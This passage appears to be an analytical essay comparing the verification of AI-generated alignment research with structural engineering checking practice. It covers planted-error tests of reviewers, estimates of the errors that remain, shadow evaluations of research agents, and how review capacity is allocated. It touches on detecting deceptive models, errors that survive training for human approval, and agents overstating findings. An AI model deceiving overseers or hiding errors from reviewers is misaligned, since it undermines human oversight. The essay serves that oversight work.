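In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether the explanation fits the data, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith would not count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research, even though it was full of new concepts, because physicists could test its predictions.

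Much of alignment research is normal science in this sense. For example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Carlsmith would automate this kind of work first, then use it to improve how people judge the rest. For instance, one AI system could argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, while a judge who knows nothing about the subject tries to pick the true one. If judges usually succeed, that is some reason to trust the method on questions where nobody knows the answer.

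A method that succeeds on questions people can check earns only some trust on those they can't, since it may work on physics problems and fail on judgments about deception. Carlsmith suggests studying how performance carries over from easy questions to harder ones that people can still check, and using the trend to predict performance on questions they can't. Bowkis and colleagues regard making that prediction as an unsolved problem. Their positions are close, since Carlsmith accepts that building the safety argument for a new model is partly conceptual work, and that a mistake there could do far more harm than a failed training run. But he is more hopeful that the first automated alignment researchers will not need conceptual breakthroughs that nobody can test.

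Another critic disputes Bowkis and colleagues' classification of writing code for an experiment as a crisp task. Unlike a programming contest, an experiment has no automatic checker that covers everything the researcher meant it to do. For example, a scoring program might have a bug that favours long answers. Every routine test would pass, because the data flows through correctly, and the agent would report that a method producing long answers works best. Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, so they may never look for this one.

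Bowkis and colleagues partly concede the critic's point when they write that apparently crisp tasks contain many judgment calls about details. Kong and colleagues found that generated code may run but implement the wrong algorithm, which also supports the critic. Carlsmith's first stage therefore takes more work, since someone who understands the experiment has to read the most important code or rebuild it. That stage is still possible because experts can review code competently, whereas no one can promise that they will judge a future AI system's motives competently.

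### Buildings that never meet their design load

The contrast with engineering is also less sharp than it looks, because most buildings never face the loads that their designers worry about. Take an earthquake with a 1-in-500 chance of occurring in any year. The chance that a building meets it within 50 years is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

so nine such buildings in ten will never show whether their designers got the calculation right. Arup warns that a design mistake can stay hidden for years, until an exceptional wind, snowfall, fire or earthquake. An engineer could make the same mistake again and again and still have an impressive list of completed buildings. When someone does discover a mistake, the firms involved usually keep it confidential to protect their reputation or their legal position. Arup thinks that this lack of feedback breeds complacency, and contrasts it with the aerospace industry,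 where companies have made flying much safer by sharing their errors.

An engineer who approves a hospital in an earthquake zone is predicting something nobody has observed. People trust the hospital because its materials and the formulas behind its design have been tested. Steelmakers pull samples of steel apart, builders crush samples of concrete, and engineers have compared the formula for buckling with many real columns. The design combines these using the rule that forces must balance, which is the same for every building.

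Engineers also learn from buildings as a group. If 10,000 buildings in different regions each have a 1-in-500 chance per year of experiencing the earthquake they were designed for, about 20 will experience it each year. A single collapse can reveal a fault shared by many other buildings. A gas explosion at Ronan Point, a London tower block, exposed design failings in buildings made from large concrete panels across the industry, and engineers changed their methods.

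Engineers can misjudge a structure even when its parts have been tested. Sleipner's steel and concrete were ordinary materials, but the rules for combining them overestimated the strength of a heavily compressed wall. Arup gives large timber buildings as a current example. Code writers wrote most of the rules when timber structures were smaller and simpler, and most fire regulations are not designed for large combustible structures. Arup advises going back to first principles when a building differs from those the rules were written for.

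### Whether research has a stock of tested parts

Some research builds on well-tested results. A mathematician can use thousands of theorems that Lean has checked, and a statistician can use formulas that have worked for a century. The machine learning literature is less reliable. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. At the NeurIPS conference, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Many of these mistakes are probably trivial, and some may be false alarms. But the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake also rose, even after allowing for the papers' length. An AI agent that builds on such papers can't assume that each one is reliable, as an engineer can with a tested beam.

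Alignment researchers also work with systems that change. Steel of a given grade will behave next year as it does now, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessors in exactly the abilities that matter. A method for detecting deception that worked on five earlier models has a limited track record, like a timber joint that has only held up small houses. Readers should be as careful about relying on it for a new model as Arup recommends being about using such a joint in a tower.

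### Splitting the claim

When a claim has no decisive test, a reader can still separate the parts that can be tested from the rest. Suppose an agent claims that its new detector will reveal whether the next model is deceiving its users.

| Part of the claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The detector recognises false answers from three small models trained to deceive | new questions for the same models |
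| It works on other models | models from other developers, trained to deceive in other ways |
| It responds to deception and not to something that often accompanies it, such as long answers | long honest answers and short deceptive ones |
| It will work on the next model, which may deceive in ways that nobody taught it | none before the model exists, and only partial ones afterwards |

The split shows where further testing stops helping. If the reader is 95% sure of each of the first three parts and 50% sure of the last, and treats them as independent, the whole claim has a probability of

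0.95³ × 0.5 ≈ 43%

Perfect tests of the first three parts would raise the reader's confidence to only 50%, and it should go no higher even if an agent wrote a hundred more papers on those parts.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will be fuzzy too, so splitting helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, however finely it was split. Putting the parts back together is also difficult when their errors are correlated.

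### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

Fuzzy claims often depend on expert review, so it helps to know how much reviewers miss. Planted errors can measure this, as well as how far two checkers' blind spots overlap. Stewart and Melchers gave practising engineers wind-load calculations for a low building, with several errors placed in them. They compared the engineers' success at finding the errors with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. The existing formulas for the effect of checking turned out to be too simple. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989) reports surveys of self-checking, detailed independent checks and quick overviews, and proposes a separate formula for each, though the data were limited and preliminary.

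Scientific reviewers have done poorly in tests with planted errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes how a medical journal invited 607 of its reviewers to assess three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major errors added. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

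AI reviewers can score higher. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents a paper, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10% on clean copies.

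These percentages can't be compared directly with the human ones, because the errors were different. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the AI systems quickly found nearly all of them, and he had to make harder ones, often by deleting information. Whoever plants the errors therefore partly determines how well the reviewers do. The choice of reviewer also matters, since catch rates differed by about 50 percentage points when Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions. Misquoted sources were especially hard to find in astrophysics. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of the misquotations, and no other system caught more than 27%.

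Scoring such a test also takes care. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) notes that the papers may already contain real mistakes, and that an automatic scorer would count finding one as a false alarm. If an AI system generates the planted errors, someone must confirm that each one is an error and not an acceptable alternative.

### Estimating the errors that remain

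The real mistakes that reviewers find along the way are useful, because they allow an estimate of how many are left. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in an AI-generated paper. The reviewers find 12 of these and also 6 real ones. They caught 60% of the planted errors, so if real errors are just as easy to find, the paper originally contained

6 / 0.6 = 10

real errors, and about 4 remain. Twenty planted errors give only a rough catch rate. At 95% confidence the true rate could lie anywhere between 36% and 81%, which would leave between about 1 and 11 errors.

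The assumption that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones matters even more.

| Share of real errors that reviewers catch | Real errors in the paper | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 15 | 9 |
| 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 20% | 30 | 24 |

In every row, the reviewers found the same 12 planted errors and 6 real ones, so no one can tell from their report which row is true.

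There are good reasons to expect one of the lower rows for AI-generated research. The errors that survive training for human approval are hard for people to spot, and some may be ones that no human would think of planting. Omissions are also a problem, since they account for all seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. An AI-generated paper that leaves out abandoned runs has the same kind of gap.

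The assumption fails if the agent has already used the reviewer. For example, an agent might send a draft with 25 errors to an AI reviewer and correct the 15 that it finds. A reader then plants 20 errors in the finished paper and sends it to the same reviewer, which finds 12 of the planted errors and none of the real ones. The formula gives zero remaining real errors, but there are 10. This is realistic because Litvak found that running the same model three times did not turn up additional errors. The reader therefore needs a reviewer that the agent could not consult.

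A different source of planted errors would help too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Those errors would probably be more like an agent's own than human-invented ones, though errors an agent hides on purpose may still differ from those it makes by accident. For AI-generated work, the 4 remaining errors in the example are best treated as a minimum.

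Testing reviewers with planted errors also requires agreement on what an error is. Experts can agree that a sign is wrong, so a test can show that a reviewer missed it. But if two experts disagree about whether an experiment measures deception at all, nobody can plant a wrong answer to that question and score the reviewer for missing it.

### Questions with unpublished answers

When readers can't judge a claim directly, they can test the system that produced it on similar questions that someone has already answered. The answers have to be unpublished, or the system might remember them or find them online. Carlsmith proposes experiments of this kind, as do Bowkis and colleagues.

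In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two such tests, which they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing for experiments, web access and several AI reviewing tools. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

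The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the one on tables scored 1, a strong rejection. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent found that a few signals from inside the model did not work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

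That leap is the sort of fuzzy judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues, and an expert who had spent months on the question saw it at once. The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that six failed statistics could not establish a general conclusion. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment, and they left more than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol used all its credit in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

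Kirgis and colleagues caution against concluding that the AI reviewers can judge research even if the agents can't do it, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, so a fair test needs some good papers too.

Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews. Their verdict applies to the systems they used and may not hold for stronger models, which they plan to test.

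Ten questions are too few to judge a particular system, because one that answered all ten correctly could still be wrong about a quarter of the time, at 95% confidence. Each question is also of limited use once its answer is public, as the answer from the paper on personas already is. The human answers may be wrong too. Nobody has an unpublished answer to compare with for the hardest question in alignment, which is how a model more capable than any person will behave.

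### Using a claim only as far as its tests reach

The remaining option is to limit how much depends on the claim. If an engineer can show that an old bridge carries 20 tonnes but cannot show that it carries 40, the owner can open it with a posted limit of 20 tonnes. The deception detector's use could be limited in a similar way. If it has passed its tests on several existing models, a developer could use it to choose which conversations people read first. Even if it misses some deceptive ones, the developer is no worse off than with a random selection, provided that people also keep reading a random sample. The same tests would not justify releasing a more capable model on the detector's results alone.

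A limit on a research claim is harder to enforce than a weight limit on a bridge. Researchers may write in an abstract that their detector "identifies deception in language models", and others may cite the claim without mentioning that the detector was tested only on small models trained to deceive. Whoever accepts the claim should therefore write the limit into it, for instance "caught 91% of false answers from three small models trained to deceive; not tested on any other model".

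The developer must still decide what to do with the next model. If the available tests cannot adequately assess it, the developer can wait, or release it with so little access and authority that misjudging it would do limited harm. Both options take time and money, and a competitor may not accept the same limits. A bridge owner who posts a 20-tonne weight limit loses some heavy traffic but usually doesn't have to worry that a rival will open an untested bridge nearby.

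## Who checks, with what skill and at what cost

An engineer who posts a weight limit on a bridge, like a reader who limits the use of a research claim, needs the skill to make the judgment and a reason to spend time on it. Structural engineering has rules that supply much of both.

### The engineer who signs

In many European countries, engineers have the authority to certify work within their field. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) describes this responsibility as personal and says that engineers cannot delegate it to tools. An engineer who signs a design therefore has something to lose if the design is wrong. Arup thinks that even physically signing a drawing helps create a sense of accountability, and regrets that this has become rarer with electronic files.

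The paperwork also records what kind of check took place, which the word "checked" alone would leave unclear. Engineering New Zealand's *Calculations Checklist* names the engineer and the checker, and the checker ticks one of three boxes: a spot check, a detailed check of more than 20% of the work, or independent calculations.

The depth of the check rises with the consequences of failure. The guide *Checking regime for permanent building works* (Dundar, 2026) relates the categories of checking to risk and proportionality. SER Ltd, which runs a certification scheme for building structures in Scotland, gives the example of a development with several houses and a care home. The engineer may register the whole development in the risk group of the houses, but must still check the care home to the standard of its own, higher group.

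Having to sign a design gives an engineer a reason to check it but does not ensure that the engineer judges it correctly. In Florida, the responsible engineer inspected the cracks in person and still saw no safety concern. A signature also does not help if the person signing lacks the skill to check the work. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* describes a 1.2-metre-high retaining wall designed by someone who was not a qualified engineer and relied on a computer program, which produced more than 40 pages of output. A chartered engineer who checked the drawings and calculations concluded that the wall could fall over.

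### When a second check is worth its cost

Checking costs money and produces nothing visible, so clients and designers are tempted to skip it. In *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989), Stewart and Melchers calculated how much checking is worth paying for in the design of a steel portal frame rafter. They compared the cost of each check with the losses it was likely to prevent, for designers with and without insurance. The best strategy was a thorough self-check plus an overview (a quick look at whether the result is reasonable). One independent check was also worth its cost if failure would be catastrophic.

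Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an independent check costs $5,000 and lowers the chance that a building collapses from 2 in 10,000 to 0.5 in 10,000. It pays for itself if a collapse would cost more than

5,000 / 0.00015 ≈ $33 million

The check prevents an average loss of only $300 if a collapse would cost $2 million, as it might for an empty warehouse, but $30,000 if the roof covers a crowd and a collapse would cost $200 million.

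The data behind the model were thin. According to *Checking Models in Structural Design*, the figures for self-checking came from students reassessing exam answers, and those for the other checks came from surveys of practising engineers. The ranking of the strategies is probably more reliable than any break-even point. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that cause repairs and delays but no collapse. GIRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025) estimates that avoidable errors of all kinds cost British construction £10–25 billion a year, so a check may pay for itself more often than it would if it only prevented collapses.

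An insured designer bears only part of the loss from a failure, and may therefore buy less checking than the people under the roof would want. This is a good reason for owners and authorities to insist on checks. Firth (2007), in *Adding confidence and reducing risk*, considers the cost of an independent check very small compared with its benefits on major projects. He is writing from his own experience, but his view fits the model, because failures of major bridges are the most likely to be catastrophic.

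### One exam question about computer output

Paying for a check is pointless if the checker can't tell a good result from a bad one. In *Are We Relying Too Much on Computers?*, a STRUCTURE magazine editorial, Huston (2007) describes grading structural engineering exams. In one question, candidates had to say whether anything was wrong with the computer output for a two-storey, single-bay frame. Of more than 400 attempts, under 5% reached the correct verdict.

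The model answer gave seven independent ways to check the computer's output. A candidate could recalculate the forces by a classic hand method, or estimate how far the frame would sway and compare that with the output. A candidate could also compare the stiffness of the members meeting at a joint with their computed bending moments.

This result comes from one exam question and may not represent the profession. Guessing yes or no would have produced far more than 5% correct answers, so the graders presumably required a sound justification, and some candidates may have suspected the right answer without being able to justify it. Candidates also worked under time pressure. But Huston saw similar lapses elsewhere. Candidates calculated that a 30-foot timber girder would sag by amounts ranging from 72 inches, a fifth of its length, to 6 × 10⁻²¹ inches, about ten million times smaller than a proton,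 and did not question either figure.

Huston's explanation is that engineers used to learn to guess well because starting with the wrong beam size could waste days of hand calculation. A program returns a new answer almost at once, so a bad guess now wastes little time and teaches little. AI systems could take this further by doing the work beginners used to learn from. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that firms may deskill their younger engineers, and suggests withholding such tools from the most junior until they have shown that they understand the process. The same advice would suit a research group, because a student who has never trained a model may not know that a flat loss curve is a warning sign.

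### More work than reviewers can read

The volume of AI-generated research to check is also a problem. The best measurements of this problem come from software, where a developer proposes a change to a program (a pull request) and a colleague reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

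| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. By these figures, the total number of pull requests with human comments rose about 1.7 times (3.1 × 21 / 39), not much more than the number of reviewers did. This suggests that people kept doing about as much careful reviewing as before and approved the rest with little scrutiny.

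Software quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. The result is less reassuring for research, because faulty software often gets noticed when it crashes or annoys a customer, while a false paper may go unnoticed.

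AI-written changes can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Submissions of research papers have surged similarly. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October, arXiv introduced a stopgap limit, which Contaldi (2026) gives as two new papers per submitter a month.

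Contaldi found that mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of the increase came from more people writing papers, so limiting how many papers each person can submit may not hold back much of it. Growth in papers outside computer science sped up soon after the release of AI models that can work on their own for long periods. The timing is some evidence that these models contributed, but mathematicians used such tools the least in the one survey Contaldi could find, and he did not try to identify which papers an AI system had written.

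Nobody has a reliable count of AI-generated papers. *MELD* (2026) presents a program for detecting AI-written text. The program flagged 47% of the texts it examined from arXiv's artificial intelligence section in January 2026 and 30% in June. The rate may have fallen only because newer models' text is harder to detect.

Contaldi's paper is an example of AI-generated research, because an AI agent collected the data, analysed them and wrote the first draft under his direction. A reader can roughly check the paper's reported 108% growth for September in a minute, since 8,203 / 3,945 is 2.08. This check would not reveal whether the agent had retrieved the wrong set of papers from the database.

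### Who answers for an AI-written paper

The server's rule on responsibility resembles the engineers'. ETV Bharat (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's computer science section, as saying that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Since May 2026, authors who evidently did not check an AI system's output face a one-year ban. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. A moderator must flag the case and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

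The evidence for a ban must be "incontrovertible". 404 Media's examples are invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note asking the author to fill in the real numbers. Invented references seem to be spreading. The Next Web describes a study that found at least one in 1 of every 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with 1 in 2,828 in 2023. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

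A more basic weakness is that the rule punishes only visible carelessness. Suppose an author posts the example claim, a rise from 73% to 77%, without looking at the agent's logs. If the references are real and the text is tidy, the author faces no penalty, even if the whole gain was due to chance. Requiring journal acceptance first also shifts the checking to the journal's reviewers without increasing it.

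Mo proposes a more precise rule, under which researchers would state in a paper which person is responsible for verifying each contribution by an AI system. For the example claim, one person might be responsible for the count of correct answers and another for the number of variants tried. Mo insists on people because an AI agent has no reputation to protect and nobody can sanction it. The engineering firm SGH and the law firm Donovan Hatem (2024) likewise write that AI is not a person and cannot legally assume a design professional's responsibility.

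Many countries require the people who design a structure to be competent, but under all these rules anyone can still put their name on a paper. An author may sincerely accept responsibility for a proof or an experiment without being able to tell whether it is sound.

### What engineering institutions ask of AI calculations

Engineering bodies have begun to publish rules for calculations produced with AI. Engineers Europe sorts uses by risk and asks only for a basic review when AI tidies up a text. A competent engineer should compare a technical summary or preliminary analysis with known data, calculations or standards. If the output influences a design decision or anything critical to safety, it needs formal verification and validation, a clear trail back to the source data and assumptions, and an independent review.

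The Institution of Structural Engineers' companion to its guide *Calculation models* tells engineers to treat a large language model as an inexperienced junior, ask it for one step at a time, and confirm that every equation it cites is in the design code. A checker should review the work as if a graduate had done it. The companion strongly discourages using a language model as the only checker. Once a designer issues the work, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for it.

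For the two strictest categories of bridge check, the designer must record which language model was used in the design. The checker should not use the same model or any tool built on it. This is hard to ensure because many firms' own tools are commercial models under another name, and a firm may have to ask its supplier which model a tool uses.

Part of this advice may already be out of date. The companion says that language models cannot reliably perform calculations, citing an answer ChatGPT gave in June 2025. A chatbot's description of its own arithmetic was weak evidence then, and newer systems calculate much better. The rules on responsibility and separate tools would make sense even for a model that rarely made mistakes. If anything, the rule on tools is too lenient, because models from different developers also miss some of the same errors.

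### Forty hours for a hundred results

Suppose an expert receives 100 AI-generated results and has 40 hours to check them. A quick check takes 15 minutes, enough to recount the main figure, compare the number of runs with the log and estimate how much of the gain could be due to luck. A full replication takes 5 hours. Quickly checking all 100 results takes 25 hours, which leaves 15 hours for three full replications.

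Suppose 20 of the 100 results are wrong, and a quick check exposes half of the wrong results while a replication exposes 90%. The expert would then find 10 errors in 25 hours by quickly checking all 100 results, but only about 1.4 (8 × 0.2 × 0.9) in 40 hours by replicating eight chosen at random.

After the quick checks, the three replications won't find many more errors, so the expert should replicate the results where an error would do the most damage and a replication could expose it. The value of replicating a result is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the damage if people rely on it, times the chance the replication would reveal the error. The figures in this table are invented.

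| Result | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance a replication reveals it | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method for a model that answers medical questions | 30% | $500,000 | 80% | $120,000 |
| Data filter on which 12 of the other results depend | 20% | $400,000 | 80% | $64,000 |
| Cheaper way to run a customer-service model | 25% | $200,000 | 80% | $40,000 |
| Claim that a detector will expose deception in the next model | 40% | $1,000,000 | 5% | $20,000 |
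| The example claim, for a trial on a company's own questions | 50% | $20,000 | 90% | $9,000 |

The expert replicates the top three. The example claim is the most likely to be wrong, but little depends on it, and the trial will test it anyway. The deception detector could do the most harm, but five hours of replication would hardly reduce that risk because the next model does not exist yet.

This plan assumes that a quick check settles each result in 15 minutes. If the checks also raise doubts about 8 of the 80 sound results, the expert has 18 doubtful results. At half an hour each, these take 9 hours, which leaves time for only one replication. It would be better to send the doubtful results back to whoever submitted them, with a question to answer.

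The submitter should probably pay for more of the checking. Producing 100 papers at $15 each costs $1,500, while 40 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000. If the reader pays for all the checking, the producer has little reason to send fewer or better results. Firth notes that in structural engineering, responsible clients and designers commission the independent check. A developer could likewise pay for a replication before asking anyone to rely on a result, as long as someone else chooses the replicator.

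If such a batch arrives every week, the expert might also use one of the three replications on a result chosen at random from those that passed. In any one week, this replication will probably find no error. But if 5 out of 50 fail over a year, the failure rate among accepted results is probably between 3% and 22%, and the expert learns whether the quick checks are good enough. Random selection also prevents producers from knowing which results won't be replicated.

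### AI reviewers

If 200 results arrive instead of 100, quick checks alone take 50 hours and the plan no longer works. An AI reviewer could do the first pass. Suppose it reads all 100 results in the original batch and flags 30, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The expert then spends 15 minutes on each flagged result and on each of 10 randomly chosen from the other 70. This takes 10 hours and leaves time for six replications instead of three.

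The saving comes with a risk, because four of the 70 results that the AI reviewer passed are wrong. The expert's sample of 10 has only a 47% chance of including any of the four, and a quick check may still miss the error. Over many batches, sampling can show that the AI reviewer misses too many errors, but it offers little protection in any one batch.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, the expert should therefore measure what share of planted errors it catches, and repeat the test when the reviewer or the system that writes the papers changes. The reviewer also needs access to the logs and code, must use a different underlying model from the agent's, and must not help polish the drafts.

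Someone also has to protect the time for human checks. At the company studied by He and colleagues, automated review replaced part of human review, although people could have used it only to find more errors. A research group could reserve the expert's ten hours in advance and require a signed, written reason for each acceptance. To explain why the 77% is not just luck, a reviewer would at least have to find out how many variants the agent tried.
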